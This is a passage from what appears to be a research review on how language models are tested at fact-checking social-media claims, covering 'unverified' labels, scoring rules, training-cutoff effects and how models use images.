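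In another error, AgentFact treated a lack of evidence as evidence of falsity when it checked a photo from the 1985 Live Aid concert. The photo does show Bono, Paul McCartney and Freddie Mercury performing together. AgentFact found that McCartney and U2, Bono's band, had performed that day, but it found no report of a joint performance and answered "false". "Unproven" would have described its evidence fairly, and its instructions included the warning that "absence of evidence does not imply falsity".

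Whether "unverified" is the right label can also depend on the date. *Rumour Evaluation with Very Large Language Models* (Shehata, Cohen and Clarke, 2024) includes in one of its prompts a tweet about rumours that Vladimir Putin had died, with the label "false". That label is obviously right today, but an ordinary reader could hardly have ruled the story out on the day of the tweet, and "unverified" would have been the better answer then. A model that has learned about later events may find such a claim easy, but its success is little evidence of how it would judge a similar rumour in its first hour.

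The "unproven" label in *RW-Post* also combines three Snopes ratings: "Unproven", "Unfounded" and "Research in Progress". The last means Snopes was still investigating the claim. If Snopes later settled such a claim but the dataset kept the old label, a model that gave the correct verdict would be marked wrong.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on RumourEval

Shehata and colleagues ran an early test of how an "unverified" option affects language models. They used 28 text-only Twitter rumours from RumourEval, a 2017 competition, and gave the models no outside evidence. The competition allowed only "true" and "false", but systems were supposed to report a confidence of zero for a rumour that nobody could verify.

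The table shows how many of the 28 rumours each model classified correctly zero-shot. In the two-step version, the model first chose between "verified" and "unverified", then labelled the verified rumours true or false.

| Model | True or false | True, false or unverified | Two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 19 | 18 | 12 |
| GPT-4 | 20 | 11 | 10 |

With a third label added, GPT-3.5-turbo gave one fewer correct answer and GPT-4 gave nine fewer. With 28 rumours, the sampling error on each score is about nine percentage points, but GPT-4's drop of 32 points is too large to dismiss as sampling error. Shehata and colleagues attribute the poor two-step results to the models' tendency to answer "unverified" for most rumours, including those known to be false. This tendency was stronger in GPT-4.

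They conclude that the models still have difficulty separating verified rumours from unverified ones. Their prompt may be partly responsible, because it defines an "unverified" tweet as one that "cannot be verified from data sources", and the models had no data sources to consult. A model that took this definition literally would label nearly every tweet "unverified". GPT-4 may have done worse than GPT-3.5-turbo because it followed the instructions more closely.

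### How scoring rewards guessing

In *RW-Post*, 814 of the 1,268 claims are labelled "false" and 71 "unproven". If a model knows how common these labels are but has no idea whether a claim is true, guessing "false" is more than eleven times as likely to earn a point as answering "unproven".

A model that labelled every true and false claim correctly but never used "unproven" would have an accuracy of 94.4%. Its macro-F1, the paper's main measure, would be only about 65 if it called all the unproven claims false. But macro-F1 does not reward caution either, because a model that answers "unproven" for a false claim still misses it, as does one that answers "true", even though answering "true" is much worse for a reader.

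The best label to guess also varies by dataset. *Reinforcement Tuning for Detecting Stances and Debunking Rumors Jointly* (2024) describes Twitter collections in which between 11% and 33% of claims are labeled "unverified". In MR2, "unverified" is the most common label, so a model that overuses it would score well there but poorly on *RW-Post*.

One remedy is to subtract points for wrong verdicts. Say a correct verdict of true or false earns 1 point, "unproven" earns 0 and a wrong verdict costs k points. A model that is right with probability p then gains from answering only if

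p − k(1 − p) > 0, or p > k / (1 + k)

Ordinary accuracy has k = 0, so any guess is worth making. With k = 1, the model should be more than 50% sure before answering, and with k = 3, more than 75%.

With k = 1, GPT-4o-mini's closed-book answers would earn about 353 points for correct verdicts and lose about 452 for wrong ones, so it would have scored higher by not answering at all. Always answering "false" would still earn 814 − 454 = 360 points, because that answer is right 64% of the time. The penalty therefore has to be large enough that always giving the most common label loses points. With k = 3, that strategy would lose 548 points, while GPT-4o-mini with evidence would gain about 670.

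### Newer tests with a "not enough evidence" label

*AVERIMATEC* (Cao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) avoids part of the confusion by tying the label to the evidence a model receives. Annotators turned fact-checks of image-and-text claims into questions and answers, using only web pages that predated the claim. Another annotator, who had not seen the fact-check, then gave a verdict from the answers alone. If the two verdicts differed, new annotators revised the evidence, and the team discarded any claim that remained in dispute. A model that receives these answers can therefore decide whether they are sufficient without guessing how far an outside investigation got.

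The test set has about 275 refuted claims, 49 supported ones, 21 with not enough evidence and 7 with conflicting or selectively chosen evidence. Given the annotators' evidence, Gemini-2.0-flash recognised 52% of the claims with not enough evidence, and three open-weight models recognised between 62% and 90%. These figures are well above GPT-4o-mini's 31% on *RW-Post*. This suggests that the clearer definition helps, though 21 claims are very few and the models differ.

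The system that scored 90% combined Qwen2.5-7B with LLaVA-NeXT. It got only 55% of the refuted claims right, so it may have scored 90% just by using the label often. Gemini was right on 82% of all claims, while always answering "refuted" would have been right on 78%. No system recognised any of the claims with conflicting evidence.

In *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task*, Cao, Deng and colleagues (2026) report a competition that used the same test set and required systems to find the evidence themselves. The next table converts the published rates for the "not enough evidence" label into numbers of claims.

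| System | Model | Overall score | "Not enough evidence" claims credited |
|---|---|---|---|
| HUMANE | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.5% | 0 of 21 |
| ADA-AGGR | Gemini 3 Pro | 53.7% | 1 of 21 |
| AIC CTU | GPT-5.1 | 34.7% | 3 of 21 |
| Organisers' baseline | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 11.4% | 4 of 21 |

The organisers attribute these low scores partly to the small number of claims and partly to the difficulty of reasoning with insufficient or conflicting evidence. The scoring method is probably another cause, because a verdict counts only if the system also recovers enough of the annotators' evidence. When there is little evidence to find, a system could correctly answer "not enough evidence" and still get no credit. The near-zero scores therefore do not show that the newer models almost never recognise a lack of evidence.

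The method for scoring evidence is unreliable. A language model rates each system's evidence by comparing it with the annotators' evidence. Its ratings correlated with human ratings at only about 0.3, while two humans' ratings correlated at about 0.5. For HUMANE, the correlation was close to zero on how much of the annotators' evidence was covered.

AIC CTU's result might be partly due to its prompt. *AIC CTU@AVerImaTeC* has GPT-5.1 rate its agreement with each label separately, so the model has to consider "Not Enough Evidence" for every claim. Three credited claims are too few to show whether this helped.

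Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, measured abstention without an evidence threshold, but on exam and document questions rather than social-media claims. They made about half of the 2,079 questions unanswerable, for example by masking part of a picture or adding a contradictory caption. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-5 abstained on 4.9% of the unanswerable exam questions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 1.2%. When the prompt warned of consequences for wrong answers, these rates rose to 37.2% and 41.7%. With the warning, GPT-5's accuracy on the answerable questions fell from 68.3% to 61.8%, and Claude's fell by one percentage point.

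How often a model answers "unverified" or abstains clearly depends a great deal on the instructions. GPT-4 overused "unverified" in 2024 when the prompt offered it as a label, while these newer models hardly ever abstained until the prompt pushed them to. When a second instance of the model checked each answer and could veto it, Claude abstained on 82.9% of the unanswerable exam questions, but its accuracy on the answerable ones dropped from 60.7% to 38.2%.

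Madhusudhan and colleagues also found that the models tended to abstain when evidence was missing altogether, but tried to reconcile evidence that was damaged or contradictory. Unverified posts often come with such evidence, as the claim about the robbery in Paris did.

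## Claims from before and after the training cutoff

A model that correctly rejects an old hoax may remember the event or a published debunking, but it can't have such memories of something that happened after its training cutoff. If a model scores lower on newer claims than on older ones of the same kind, the difference is an estimate of how much memory raised its score on the older claims.

Post-4V and *XFacta* both use recent posts for this reason, but neither has a matching series of older ones. In January, Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues (2026) presented *VeriTaS*, a dataset with the same number of claims for every quarter since the start of 2020. They revised it in April and have promised to add a new set each quarter until at least the end of 2028.

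### How VeriTaS is built

The revised version has 25,000 claims in 54 languages, with 1,000 for each quarter through the first quarter of 2026. The claims come from reviews by professional fact-checkers, who publish their verdicts in a machine-readable format called ClaimReview. Language models then find the original post, keep the pictures or videos that belong to the claim, rewrite the claim as a short self-contained statement and convert the fact-checker's verdict into scores.

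Only about 0.4% of the reviews yield a claim that is acceptable without correction, so language models also wrote corrected versions of false claims to balance the set. A corrected version of the Wizards post, for example, might say that the team won a playoff series in 2017. In each quarter, half of the claims are "intact" and half are "compromised", apart from a few that nobody could settle.

VeriTaS scores four things separately: whether the picture or video is authentic, whether the claim describes it correctly, whether the statement is true, and whether missing context makes it misleading. The overall score is the worst of the last three, so a generated picture does not lower the overall score of a claim that presents it as generated. For the Paris post, the assessment would stop once the picture was found not to show the victims, and the robbery would not be scored separately.

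### Squared error

A model answers with a number between −1 (certainly compromised) and +1 (certainly intact), with 0 for complete uncertainty. Its error on a claim is the square of the distance between its answer and the correct score:

error = (answer − correct score)²

If the correct score is −1, answering −1 gives an error of 0, answering 0 gives an error of 1, and answering +1 gives an error of 4. Always answering 0 gives an average error of about 1. Always answering −1 gives an average of about 2, because half of the claims are intact, so a model can't do well by repeating one label.

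This measure rewards a model for admitting doubt. Suppose a claim has a 20% chance of being true. The expected errors for two possible answers are:

Answering −1: 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 4 = 0.80

Answering −0.6: 0.8 × 0.16 + 0.2 × 2.56 = 0.64

With a probability p that the claim is true, the best answer is 2p − 1, and its expected error is 4p(1 − p).

An uncertain score can do well under squared error but badly under accuracy. To measure accuracy, Rothermel and colleagues count scores below −1/3 as "compromised", scores above +1/3 as "intact" and everything between as "not enough information". Only 94 of the 25,000 claims belong in the middle group. If a model thinks a claim has a 40% chance of being true, its best answer under squared error is −0.2, which will almost certainly be marked wrong when accuracy is measured. Answering −1 would be right 60% of the time, but its expected squared error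 is 1.6, compared with 0.96 for −0.2.

Error and accuracy can rank models differently. On the claims from the first quarter of 2026, without search, Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest error, 0.453, but an accuracy of only 62.2%. Gemini 3 Flash had an error of 0.632 and an accuracy of 81.4%.

Claude missed 37.8% of the claims. Even if these misses accounted for all of its error, their average error would be only about 1.2 (0.453 / 0.378), not much more than the error from answering 0. At most about a fifth of them can have been complete reversals, such as +1 for a claim whose correct score was −1. For Gemini, the same calculation gives an average of up to 3.4 per miss. Gemini was right more often, but it may also have been much more confident when it was wrong.

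Someone who needs a yes or no for every claim could still read a hedged score of −0.2 as a weak "no". Three-way accuracy ignores that information, so 62.2% probably understates how much Claude could tell about these claims. Search can also reduce error while lowering accuracy. For Gemini 3 Pro on claims from late 2025, error fell from 0.55 to 0.39 with search, and accuracy fell from 81.9% to 74.6%.

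### The rise in error after the cutoff

Rothermel and colleagues tested the models closed-book on 100 claims from each quarter. Across models, the average error rose from about 0.6 before the training cutoff to above 0.8 after it. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it rose from about 0.3 to over 0.7. Always answering 0, which requires no knowledge, gives an error of about 1, so Gemini lost more than half of its advantage over that baseline.

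Rothermel and colleagues found the same rise among claims that consist of text alone. They checked these separately because the newer claims might be harder. Videos make up a growing share of them, and several of the tested models receive a video only as five still frames.

This check also accounts for the growth of AI-generated media. By the last quarter of 2025, more than 25% of the checked claims involved such media, and general-purpose models are poor at recognising it. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro told real crisis videos from generated ones with a balanced accuracy of 63.4%, and two versions of the open-weight Qwen 3.5 reached about 53%. Guessing gives 50%. Generated media could well raise the error on recent posts, but not on claims without media.

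Topics and wording may also have changed, and a text-only comparison doesn't rule that out. Better evidence for the role of background knowledge is that error rises after each model's own cutoff. Gemini 3.1 Pro's stated cutoff is January 2025 and GPT-5.2's is August 2025, so claims from spring 2025 are new to Gemini but may be familiar to GPT-5.2. If claims had become harder in general, error would rise for both models at the same time.

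The timing is only approximate, partly because each point on the published curves averages 200 claims, or about half a year. *LLMLagBench* (2025), which tests models on dated events, also found that stated cutoffs can be wrong by months or years and that one model can have several partial cutoffs. These problems would normally blur a drop at the cutoff rather than create one.

Earlier findings were mixed. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) cites one study that found no abrupt drop and another that found a decline only for true claims. The rise in VeriTaS is large enough, especially for Gemini, that a sizeable memory effect is hard to doubt. But it doesn't show whether the models remembered the events or the fact-checks, since both were usually online before the cutoff.

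### New claims that old knowledge can settle

Most models did better than always answering 0 even on claims from after the cutoff. One likely reason is that old facts can settle new claims, as with the Margaret Hamilton photograph in Post-4V. He and colleagues measured how often this happens.

He and colleagues collected 901 English claims from October to December 2025 and asked six models to write a fact-check of each without looking anything up. GPT-4o-mini then extracted the pieces of evidence from the model's article and from the human fact-checker's. They paired the two lists to maximize total similarity, then divided that total by the number of pieces of evidence in the human article. They flagged a claim as "potentially contaminated" for a model if the result passed a threshold on three measures of similarity.

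Between 17% and 29% of the claims were flagged, depending on the model. One was the true claim that an English town had cancelled its New Year's Eve fireworks so that a walrus could sleep. A fact-checker wrote about the claim in December 2025, but the cancellation happened in Scarborough in 2022. Another was the false claim that British residents over 60 could get a free television licence for life. The actual rules had been public since 2020.

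A third claim was that Barron Trump had announced a run for the US Senate in 2028. The models' background knowledge included his birth year, 2006, and the minimum age for senators, 30, which together imply that he would be too young to serve. This makes the claim unlikely but doesn't refute it, because someone too young to serve can still announce a campaign.

He and colleagues then let the models search the web using the fact-checking system DEFAME. The table compares the models' macro-F1 scores, in percent, on the flagged claims and on the rest.

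| Model | Claims flagged | Macro-F1, flagged claims | Macro-F1, other claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 17.1 | 57.7 | 52.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 20.1 | 61.2 | 49.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 20.3 | 54.8 | 52.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22.9 | 61.1 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.0 | 56.4 | 46.8 |
| Qwen 3.5, 122 billion parameters | 29.3 | 57.5 | 47.2 |

All six models did better on the flagged claims, though the differences for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek were not statistically significant. Qwen and Gemini 3 Pro, whose accuracy dropped most on the other claims, switched to a new aspect of the topic less often when searching on flagged claims. Background knowledge seems to have made their searches more targeted, so it can improve a model's score even when the model has a search engine.

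The flagging itself is rough. GPT-4o-mini's cutoff is October 2023, almost two years before GPT-5.2's, yet it had more flagged claims. A model can also produce plausible evidence without knowing that it is correct, and the method measures similarity rather than truth. When two people judged a sample of 180 claims, two of the three similarity measures agreed with them on 76% and 82% of it. (He and colleagues took the threshold for the third from earlier work.)

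"Contamination" is a reasonable word for this when testing how well a system searches. But for a fact-checker, the minimum age for senators is background knowledge that will still be useful next year, whereas a remembered verdict applies to only one hoax. The VeriTaS comparison mostly captures knowledge that stops at the cutoff, while the method of He and colleagues captures both kinds.

On the 154 claims that no measure had flagged for any model, the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.2 had the highest macro-F1, at 55.9, and Gemini 3 Flash had the highest accuracy, at 63.6%. Always answering "refuted" would have been more accurate, at 68.2%, because 105 of the claims were false.

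### Closed-source and open-weight models in early 2026

The VeriTaS set for the first quarter of 2026 gives the most useful comparison of closed-source and open-weight models. Its claims are newer than all the training cutoffs stated for the tested models, but Qwen's makers don't state one. In the search condition, each model could run up to five Google searches per claim. The search tool discarded anything published after the claim and supplied the full text of up to three pages per search.

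The table gives squared errors, so lower is better. The last two columns are for the sample of 100 claims from every quarter since 2020.

| Model | Access | Early 2026, no search | Early 2026, search | Since 2020, no search | Since 2020, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | closed-source | 0.453 | 0.183 | 0.363 | 0.305 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | closed-source | 0.632 | 0.275 | 0.334 | 0.158 |
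| GPT-5.2 | closed-source | 0.701 | 0.353 | 0.520 | 0.325 |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | open-weight | 0.675 | 0.360 | 0.525 | 0.265 |
| Qwen 3.5, 397 billion | open-weight | 0.887 | 0.318 | 0.600 | 0.267 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | open-weight | 0.943 | 0.863 | 0.735 | 0.641 |

Each figure comes from a single run, and with 1,000 claims the sampling error is up to about 0.05. Claude's lead on the new claims exceeds this error, but the differences between GPT-5.2, Gemma and Qwen with search are too small to rank them.

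In the first version of their paper, Rothermel and colleagues wrote of a "substantial performance gap" between open and proprietary models, but the only open-weight model they had tested by then was Llama 4 Maverick. The later results don't support such a general statement. With search, Gemma and Qwen come close to GPT-5.2, and Gemma also does so without it, which suggests that the original gap reflected Llama's performance more than that of open-weight models in general. The best closed-source model is still clearly ahead of the best open-weight one.

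On claims from early 2026, Qwen without search did only slightly better than always answering 0, but with search it had the third-lowest error in the table. It evidently knew little that helped with these claims but could use evidence well. The much smaller Qwen model in *XFacta* lost accuracy with most kinds of search, so open-weight models have improved a great deal at using search results, whether through size or better training.

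Without search, all six models had a higher error on the new claims than on the sample since 2020. Part of the difference may come from the material, because an improved download tool recovered more pictures and videos for early 2026. With search, five of the six still did worse on the new claims. Claude's error was lower on the new claims (0.183) than on the sample since 2020 (0.305), which memory of old fact-checks can't explain.

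Search may not fully replace memory, because the evidence needed to check a claim may not exist yet when the claim appears. If misinformation usually spreads before anyone publishes good evidence against it, even a perfect system will fail on some claims on the day they appear. *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) separates two ways later information leaks into a test: through what a model memorised in training and through documents written after the claim. The date filter in VeriTaS blocks most of the leakage through documents, so its search condition is stricter than the one in *XFacta*.

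*No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* also says that no dataset yet pairs claims from after the cutoff with dated evidence. VeriTaS with its filter comes close, as does *LiveFact* by Xu, Jin and colleagues, a regularly updated test in which the available evidence changes over time.

Giving every model the same search tool makes the comparison fairer but less like ordinary use. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026) tested closed-source and open-weight models on 144 general questions about fast-changing facts, not on rumours. GPT-5.4 answered 48.6% of the questions correctly without search and 70.1% with OpenAI's own search tool. With Tavily, a search service that any model can use, it answered only 41.0% correctly, about the same as the 40.3% for the open-weight Qwen 3.8 (27 billion parameters).

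OpenAI's tool barely helped Qwen, which reached 42.4% with it, so the advantage seems to come from combining GPT-5.4 with its maker's tool. Users of closed-source models usually get such a combination. VeriTaS may therefore understate what these models can do in their makers' products.

The failures that the researchers examined more often involved a mistake after the search had returned its results than a mistake in searching. For GPT-5.4, 88.9% involved the first kind of mistake and 27.8% the second, with some involving both. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 100% and 23.1%.

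No VeriTaS results for later quarters seem to have appeared by early December 2026. The strongest models now available are newer than all those in the table and will have later cutoffs, so some of the early-2026 claims may already be in their training data. Testing these models fairly will require newer claims.

### Claims and labels written by language models

About half of the claims in VeriTaS are corrections written by language models. If these have a recognisable style, a model could label them "intact" without any factual knowledge. Rothermel and colleagues used other language models to remove corrections that seemed too specific or unlike something people would share, but acknowledge that some of the rest are wordy or unnatural.

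A test for a stylistic shortcut compared 147 original intact claims with 300 corrections. GPT-5.2 had lower error on the corrections (0.460 vs. 0.577) but also lower accuracy (66.3% vs. 71.4%). Gemini 3 Pro had almost the same error on both and was about five points less accurate on the corrections. A strong stylistic shortcut should have made the corrections easier on both measures. But the test covers only two models, and a model trained on VeriTaS might still learn to recognise the style.

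The same experiment included 300 compromised claims. GPT-5.2 was biased towards calling claims compromised. It classified 82.0% of the compromised claims correctly, and its error on them was 0.189, less than half its error on either kind of intact claim. Gemini 3 Pro leaned towards calling claims intact, recognising 74.7% of the compromised claims and 88.4% of the original intact ones.

Models related to those tested also helped set the labels. GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 4 Maverick each scored every claim after reading the fact-checker's article, and the final label is the average of their scores. A tested model might therefore have a lower error because it interprets articles the way a related labelling model does. But Llama 4 Maverick helped set the labels and still had the highest error in the table, so the advantage can't be large.

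Rothermel and colleagues also rebuilt 689 claims from late 2025 using Gemini models instead of the original GPT models. The overall scores hardly changed, with a squared difference of 0.0069, which shows that the choice of models for writing the claims matters little. The same four models labeled the claims both times, so the comparison doesn't test the choice of labeling models.

As a more direct check on the automatic scores, at least two native or fluent speakers read the fact-check for each of 204 claims and scored the claim themselves. The three-way labels matched for 97.5% of the claims, and the squared error between the human and automatic overall scores was 0.034. That error is far below any tested model's, so bad labels can't account for much of the models' error.

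Agreement was much lower on whether a picture or video was authentic, at 72.8%. Many of these cases are unclear even to people, such as an unedited recording of a staged scene or a genuine screenshot that contains a fake picture. Authenticity doesn't count towards the overall score, so the problem hardly affects the model comparison, but it makes the 25% figure for AI-generated media less certain.

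VeriTaS leaves out claims on which the four judges disagreed strongly, which also makes its labels look more reliable. These claims are probably among the hardest to classify, and real fact-checkers can't skip them.

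## Tests that remove or change the image

The models tested on VeriTaS and *XFacta* judged each claim together with its picture, so their scores don't show how much the pictures contributed. A researcher can measure this by giving a model the same claim with its picture, without it, and with a different picture, then checking whether the verdict changes.

A model's verdict should change with the image only if the image affects whether the post is true. The claim that the Wizards had not won a playoff series since 1979 is false with any picture. But a caption about people falling from the World Trade Center is false with the photo of the Lahore fire and true with a genuine photo of the attacks. A model that gives both versions of that post the same verdict either did not use the image or did not recognize what it shows.

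Removing a picture also tests something different from replacing it. *Using Perspectival Words Is Harder Than Vocabulary Words for Humans* (2025) reports both tests for GPT-4o on a language task unrelated to misinformation. Accuracy was 70% with no picture, 63% with an empty one and 27% with an unrelated one. Without a picture, GPT-4o could still use the text, but the unrelated picture apparently misled it.

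### What an unchanged score can mean

If accuracy stays the same without the picture, the picture may have been unnecessary, as when a portrait of a politician accompanies a claim about what he said. The model may also have failed to use a picture it needed, or the picture may have helped with some posts and caused errors on about as many others. Any of these could explain the *RW-Post* result, where adding the picture barely changed GPT-4o-mini's score once the model had evidence.

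Comparing the verdicts post by post shows whether gains and losses cancelled out. Someone also has to judge whether each post can be correctly classified without its picture, to distinguish pictures that were unnecessary from those the model ignored.

### Pictures as evidence for text claims

*Is a Picture Worth a Thousand Words?* (2026) makes both checks. Four multimodal models judged text claims from MOCHEG as "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information", first with only the fact-checkers' text evidence and then with a picture added. The picture was either one the fact-checkers had used or the closest match that a search program found. The table gives accuracy in percent on the test set of 2,442 claims.

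| Model | Text evidence only | With fact-checkers' picture | With retrieved picture | Best input for each claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.2 | 63.5 | 63.0 | 68.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.7 | 62.0 | 59.6 | 69.2 |
| Qwen2-VL, 7 billion parameters | 50.9 | 50.6 | 49.0 | 54.7 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, 11 billion | 49.6 | 46.2 | 41.2 | 59.0 |

Every model did worse with pictures, although the fact-checkers' own pictures cost three of the four less than a point.

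The last column counts a claim as correct if the model got it right with any of the inputs. The researchers present this as an upper bound on what choosing the right input could achieve, but the bound is loose because extra attempts also give the model more chances to be right by luck. A model that guessed at random among three labels would be right 33% of the time with one guess, and would be right at least once in three independent guesses 70% of the time.

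On the validation set of 1,490 claims, adding the picture corrected 51 of GPT-4o's wrong answers and made 61 right ones wrong. Accuracy fell by only 0.7 points, even though 112 answers changed between right and wrong. The pictures seem to have helped GPT-4o about as often as they hurt it, since 112 coin flips would split at least this unevenly about 40% of the time.

Two annotators then judged whether each of the 112 pictures was necessary, meaning that it gave information that was missing from the text evidence and needed to check the claim. They called 32 necessary. The other 80 repeated the text, left out the main person or event, or just showed someone's face. One necessary picture was a still from *The Simpsons* in which the mayor cancels his trip to the Bahamas because of an epidemic. The claim was about that scene, while the text evidence was about the real mayor of Austin, who had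 gone to Mexico.

Whether a picture was necessary was clearly associated with whether it helped. But the annotators looked only at pictures that had changed the outcome, so 32 out of 112 does not estimate how often claims need a picture.

The researchers also built AMuFC, a system that uses pictures selectively. Llama 3.2 Vision generates a comment on whether the picture is necessary, and Qwen2-VL takes that comment as input before giving a verdict. Both models had extra training on MOCHEG, so this is not a zero-shot test. Adding the comments raised accuracy from 56.3% to 61.2%, and from 47.7% to 54.6% when the system had to retrieve its evidence. The comments also helped on a set of financial claims and on 621 recent PolitiFact claims with evidence from the web.

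When the system only withheld the pictures that Llama judged unnecessary, accuracy reached 57.4% and 49.2%, so leaving pictures out accounted for less than half of the gain. Llama also has to analyse the claim and the text evidence to write its comments, so Qwen may have benefited mainly from a second model's analysis.

In this experiment, the pictures were evidence for a claim made in words. An out-of-context image is part of what the model has to check, so it cannot be left out.

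### Posts that one half gives away

Some posts can be identified as misinformation from the image or the text alone. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Modality Bias*, call this *modality bias*. Their examples are a picture of an impossibly fat cat and a text announcing that Adolf Hitler has come back to life. They used three measures to look for the bias in MMFakeBench and in Fakeddit, a collection of more than 680,000 Reddit posts.

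*Modality benefit* compares three trained detectors, which see the image, the text or both. It uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among players. V is 0 if a detector is wrong and otherwise the number of inputs it used, 1 or 2:

benefit of image = ½ × [V(image) + V(both) − V(text)]

benefit of text = ½ × [V(text) + V(both) − V(image)]

Whichever half has the larger benefit counts as dominant, and the post is "balanced" if the benefits are equal. The image's benefit minus the text's benefit equals V(image) − V(text), so the detector that sees both does not affect the classification. A post is therefore balanced if the image and the text are each enough on their own to classify it correctly, and also if no detector classifies it correctly.

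*Modality flow* uses the attention inside MiniCPM-V 2.6, a multimodal model, to estimate whether the image or text tokens affect its answer more. *Modality causal effect* separates the main object from the background and the key words from the rest of the text, then calculates which of these has the largest effect on the verdict. A majority vote combines the three measures.

As a check, three annotators rated 300 posts from each dataset on how well someone could predict the answer from the image alone, from the text alone, or only from the two together.

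| Dataset | Image alone | Text alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fakeddit | 15% | 10% | 75% |
| MMFakeBench | 13% | 13% | 74% |

The vote agreed with the annotators on 79.3% of the Fakeddit posts and 83.3% of the MMFakeBench posts. Always answering "both together" would have agreed on about 75% and 74%, and each measure alone did worse than this baseline. The human ratings are therefore the better guide. They imply that a model given only the text would have good grounds for judging only about one in eight MMFakeBench posts.

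Trained models can score far higher, but for the wrong reasons. After training, MiniCPM-V classified all 400 validation posts from MMFakeBench correctly from the pictures alone, and Llama 3, a text-only model, did the same from the text alone. A detector that judges content should not be able to do this, because some of the fakes pair a true text with a false or unrelated picture. The models probably learned traces of how the dataset was made, or had seen very similar posts in training.

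Sharma and Patil (2026) found in *What Improves Multimodal Misinformation Detection?* that simpler trained classifiers lost 10 points of accuracy on MMFakeBench without the pictures and 5 without the text. On MiRAGeNews, a collection with AI-generated news pictures, removing the pictures lowered accuracy by 27 points. A classifier that had learned what generated pictures look like would show this pattern.

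A zero-shot model has much less chance to learn such traces, but its score can still come mostly from the text. Lin and colleagues cite a finding that text-only methods can beat multimodal ones on COSMOS, so GPT-4V's high score on that dataset is weak evidence that it used the images.

### Failures of recognition and recall

A change in score doesn't show why a model misjudged a picture. The model may have failed to recognise the person or place, as when LLaVA-13b saw only "two women" in the photo of Margaret Hamilton and rejected a true claim. None of these studies measures how often this happens. A study could do so by adding the person's name to the prompt and checking whether the verdict changes.

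A model may also recognise the subject but not recall the relevant fact. In the closest reported case, the photo of supposed Vietnam veterans, GPT-4V named the wrong film but still reached the correct verdict. None of the reported cases clearly shows a wrong verdict caused by failed recall alone. Geng and colleagues classed some of GPT-4V's errors as "lack of knowledge", but this category doesn't separate recognition from recall.

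### Missing an alteration

*Seeing Through Deception* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) measures missed alterations much better. It started from 2,000 news items, each with a photo, a caption and a trustworthy article, and used AI models to replace either the caption or the photo with a faithful or misleading version. It excluded items about identifiable people, so recognising faces could not help. The tested models also received the article, so they did not need to know about the event. The table shows the results for replaced photos, in percent.

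| Model | Subtly misleading photos caught | Strongly misleading photos caught | Faithful photos accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.3 | 73.9 | 80.3 |
| GPT-4o | 51.7 | 69.3 | 78.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 72 billion parameters | 28.8 | 42.2 | 88.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 21.3 | 35.8 | 94.6 |

GPT-4o detected about half of the subtly misleading photos but also flagged 22% of the faithful ones. Gemini identified the photo as the problem in only 35.5% of the subtle cases, and about a third of its correct verdicts in those cases were for the wrong reason.

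In one example, the article and caption reported a fire at a powerhouse, and the generated picture added a crowd watching fireworks. GPT-4o-mini missed the fireworks but detected them when a better image generator made them more vivid. Better generators made detection easier in this test because the models had to identify what a picture showed, not whether AI had made it. Edits to real photos were harder to detect. In samples of 200, GPT-4o detected 66% of the subtly misleading pictures from the better generator but only 48% of the subtle edits.

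A model can pass an image-removal test and still miss changes to the image. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) asked open-weight models whether a certain object was in a picture. Without the picture, accuracy fell from at least 94% to between 50% and 57%, so the models clearly used it. But when the researchers replaced the object with an unrelated one, six models still said the original object was there in 27% to 63% of cases. The rest of the scene probably suggested the original object, as a baseball game suggests a baseball glove.

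The image encoder may lose some detail, but this does not fully explain why models miss changes to a picture. *Seeing or Knowing?* (2026) reconstructed altered pictures from the last layer of three multimodal models. Fine textures were poor, but the altered objects were still there, so the models had the information and did not use it. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) likewise reports that wrong answers about altered pictures often match what would be expected of an ordinary picture. Showing the original next to the altered version often helped, but not consistently. A model may therefore miss the change even when reverse image search finds the original.

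### Taking agreement as proof

A genuine photo can make a false caption more convincing. One misleading caption in the dataset by Wu and colleagues says that secret underwater nuclear tests broke the icebergs in a photo. The photo does show broken icebergs, but it doesn't show what broke them.

The tests measured how often models caught subtly misleading captions when one part of the material was missing. The photos here are the originals, and the figures are percentages.

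| Model | Photo and caption | Caption and article | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 21.8 | 63.4 | 70.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 72 billion parameters | 10.6 | 53.6 | 49.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 32 billion | 6.2 | 35.8 | 27.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.6 | 36.8 | 18.8 |

Adding the photo to the caption and article helped GPT-4o but halved GPT-4o-mini's detection rate. Wu and colleagues conclude that smaller models rely too much on the match between picture and caption. This comparison is the most direct evidence for that explanation, but it covers only misleading captions, so the photo may instead have made GPT-4o-mini more willing to accept any caption. Repeating the test with unrelated photos would help separate the two explanations.

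Plebe, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Images Amplify Misinformation Sharing in Vision-Language Models*, asked four models how likely a user would be to share each of 500 PolitiFact items, with and without the picture. Pictures raised the sharing rate by 14.5% for false items and 5.3% for true ones. A blank image made no significant difference, so the content of the pictures mattered. However, the test measured willingness to share, and a picture could make an item more interesting without making it more believable.

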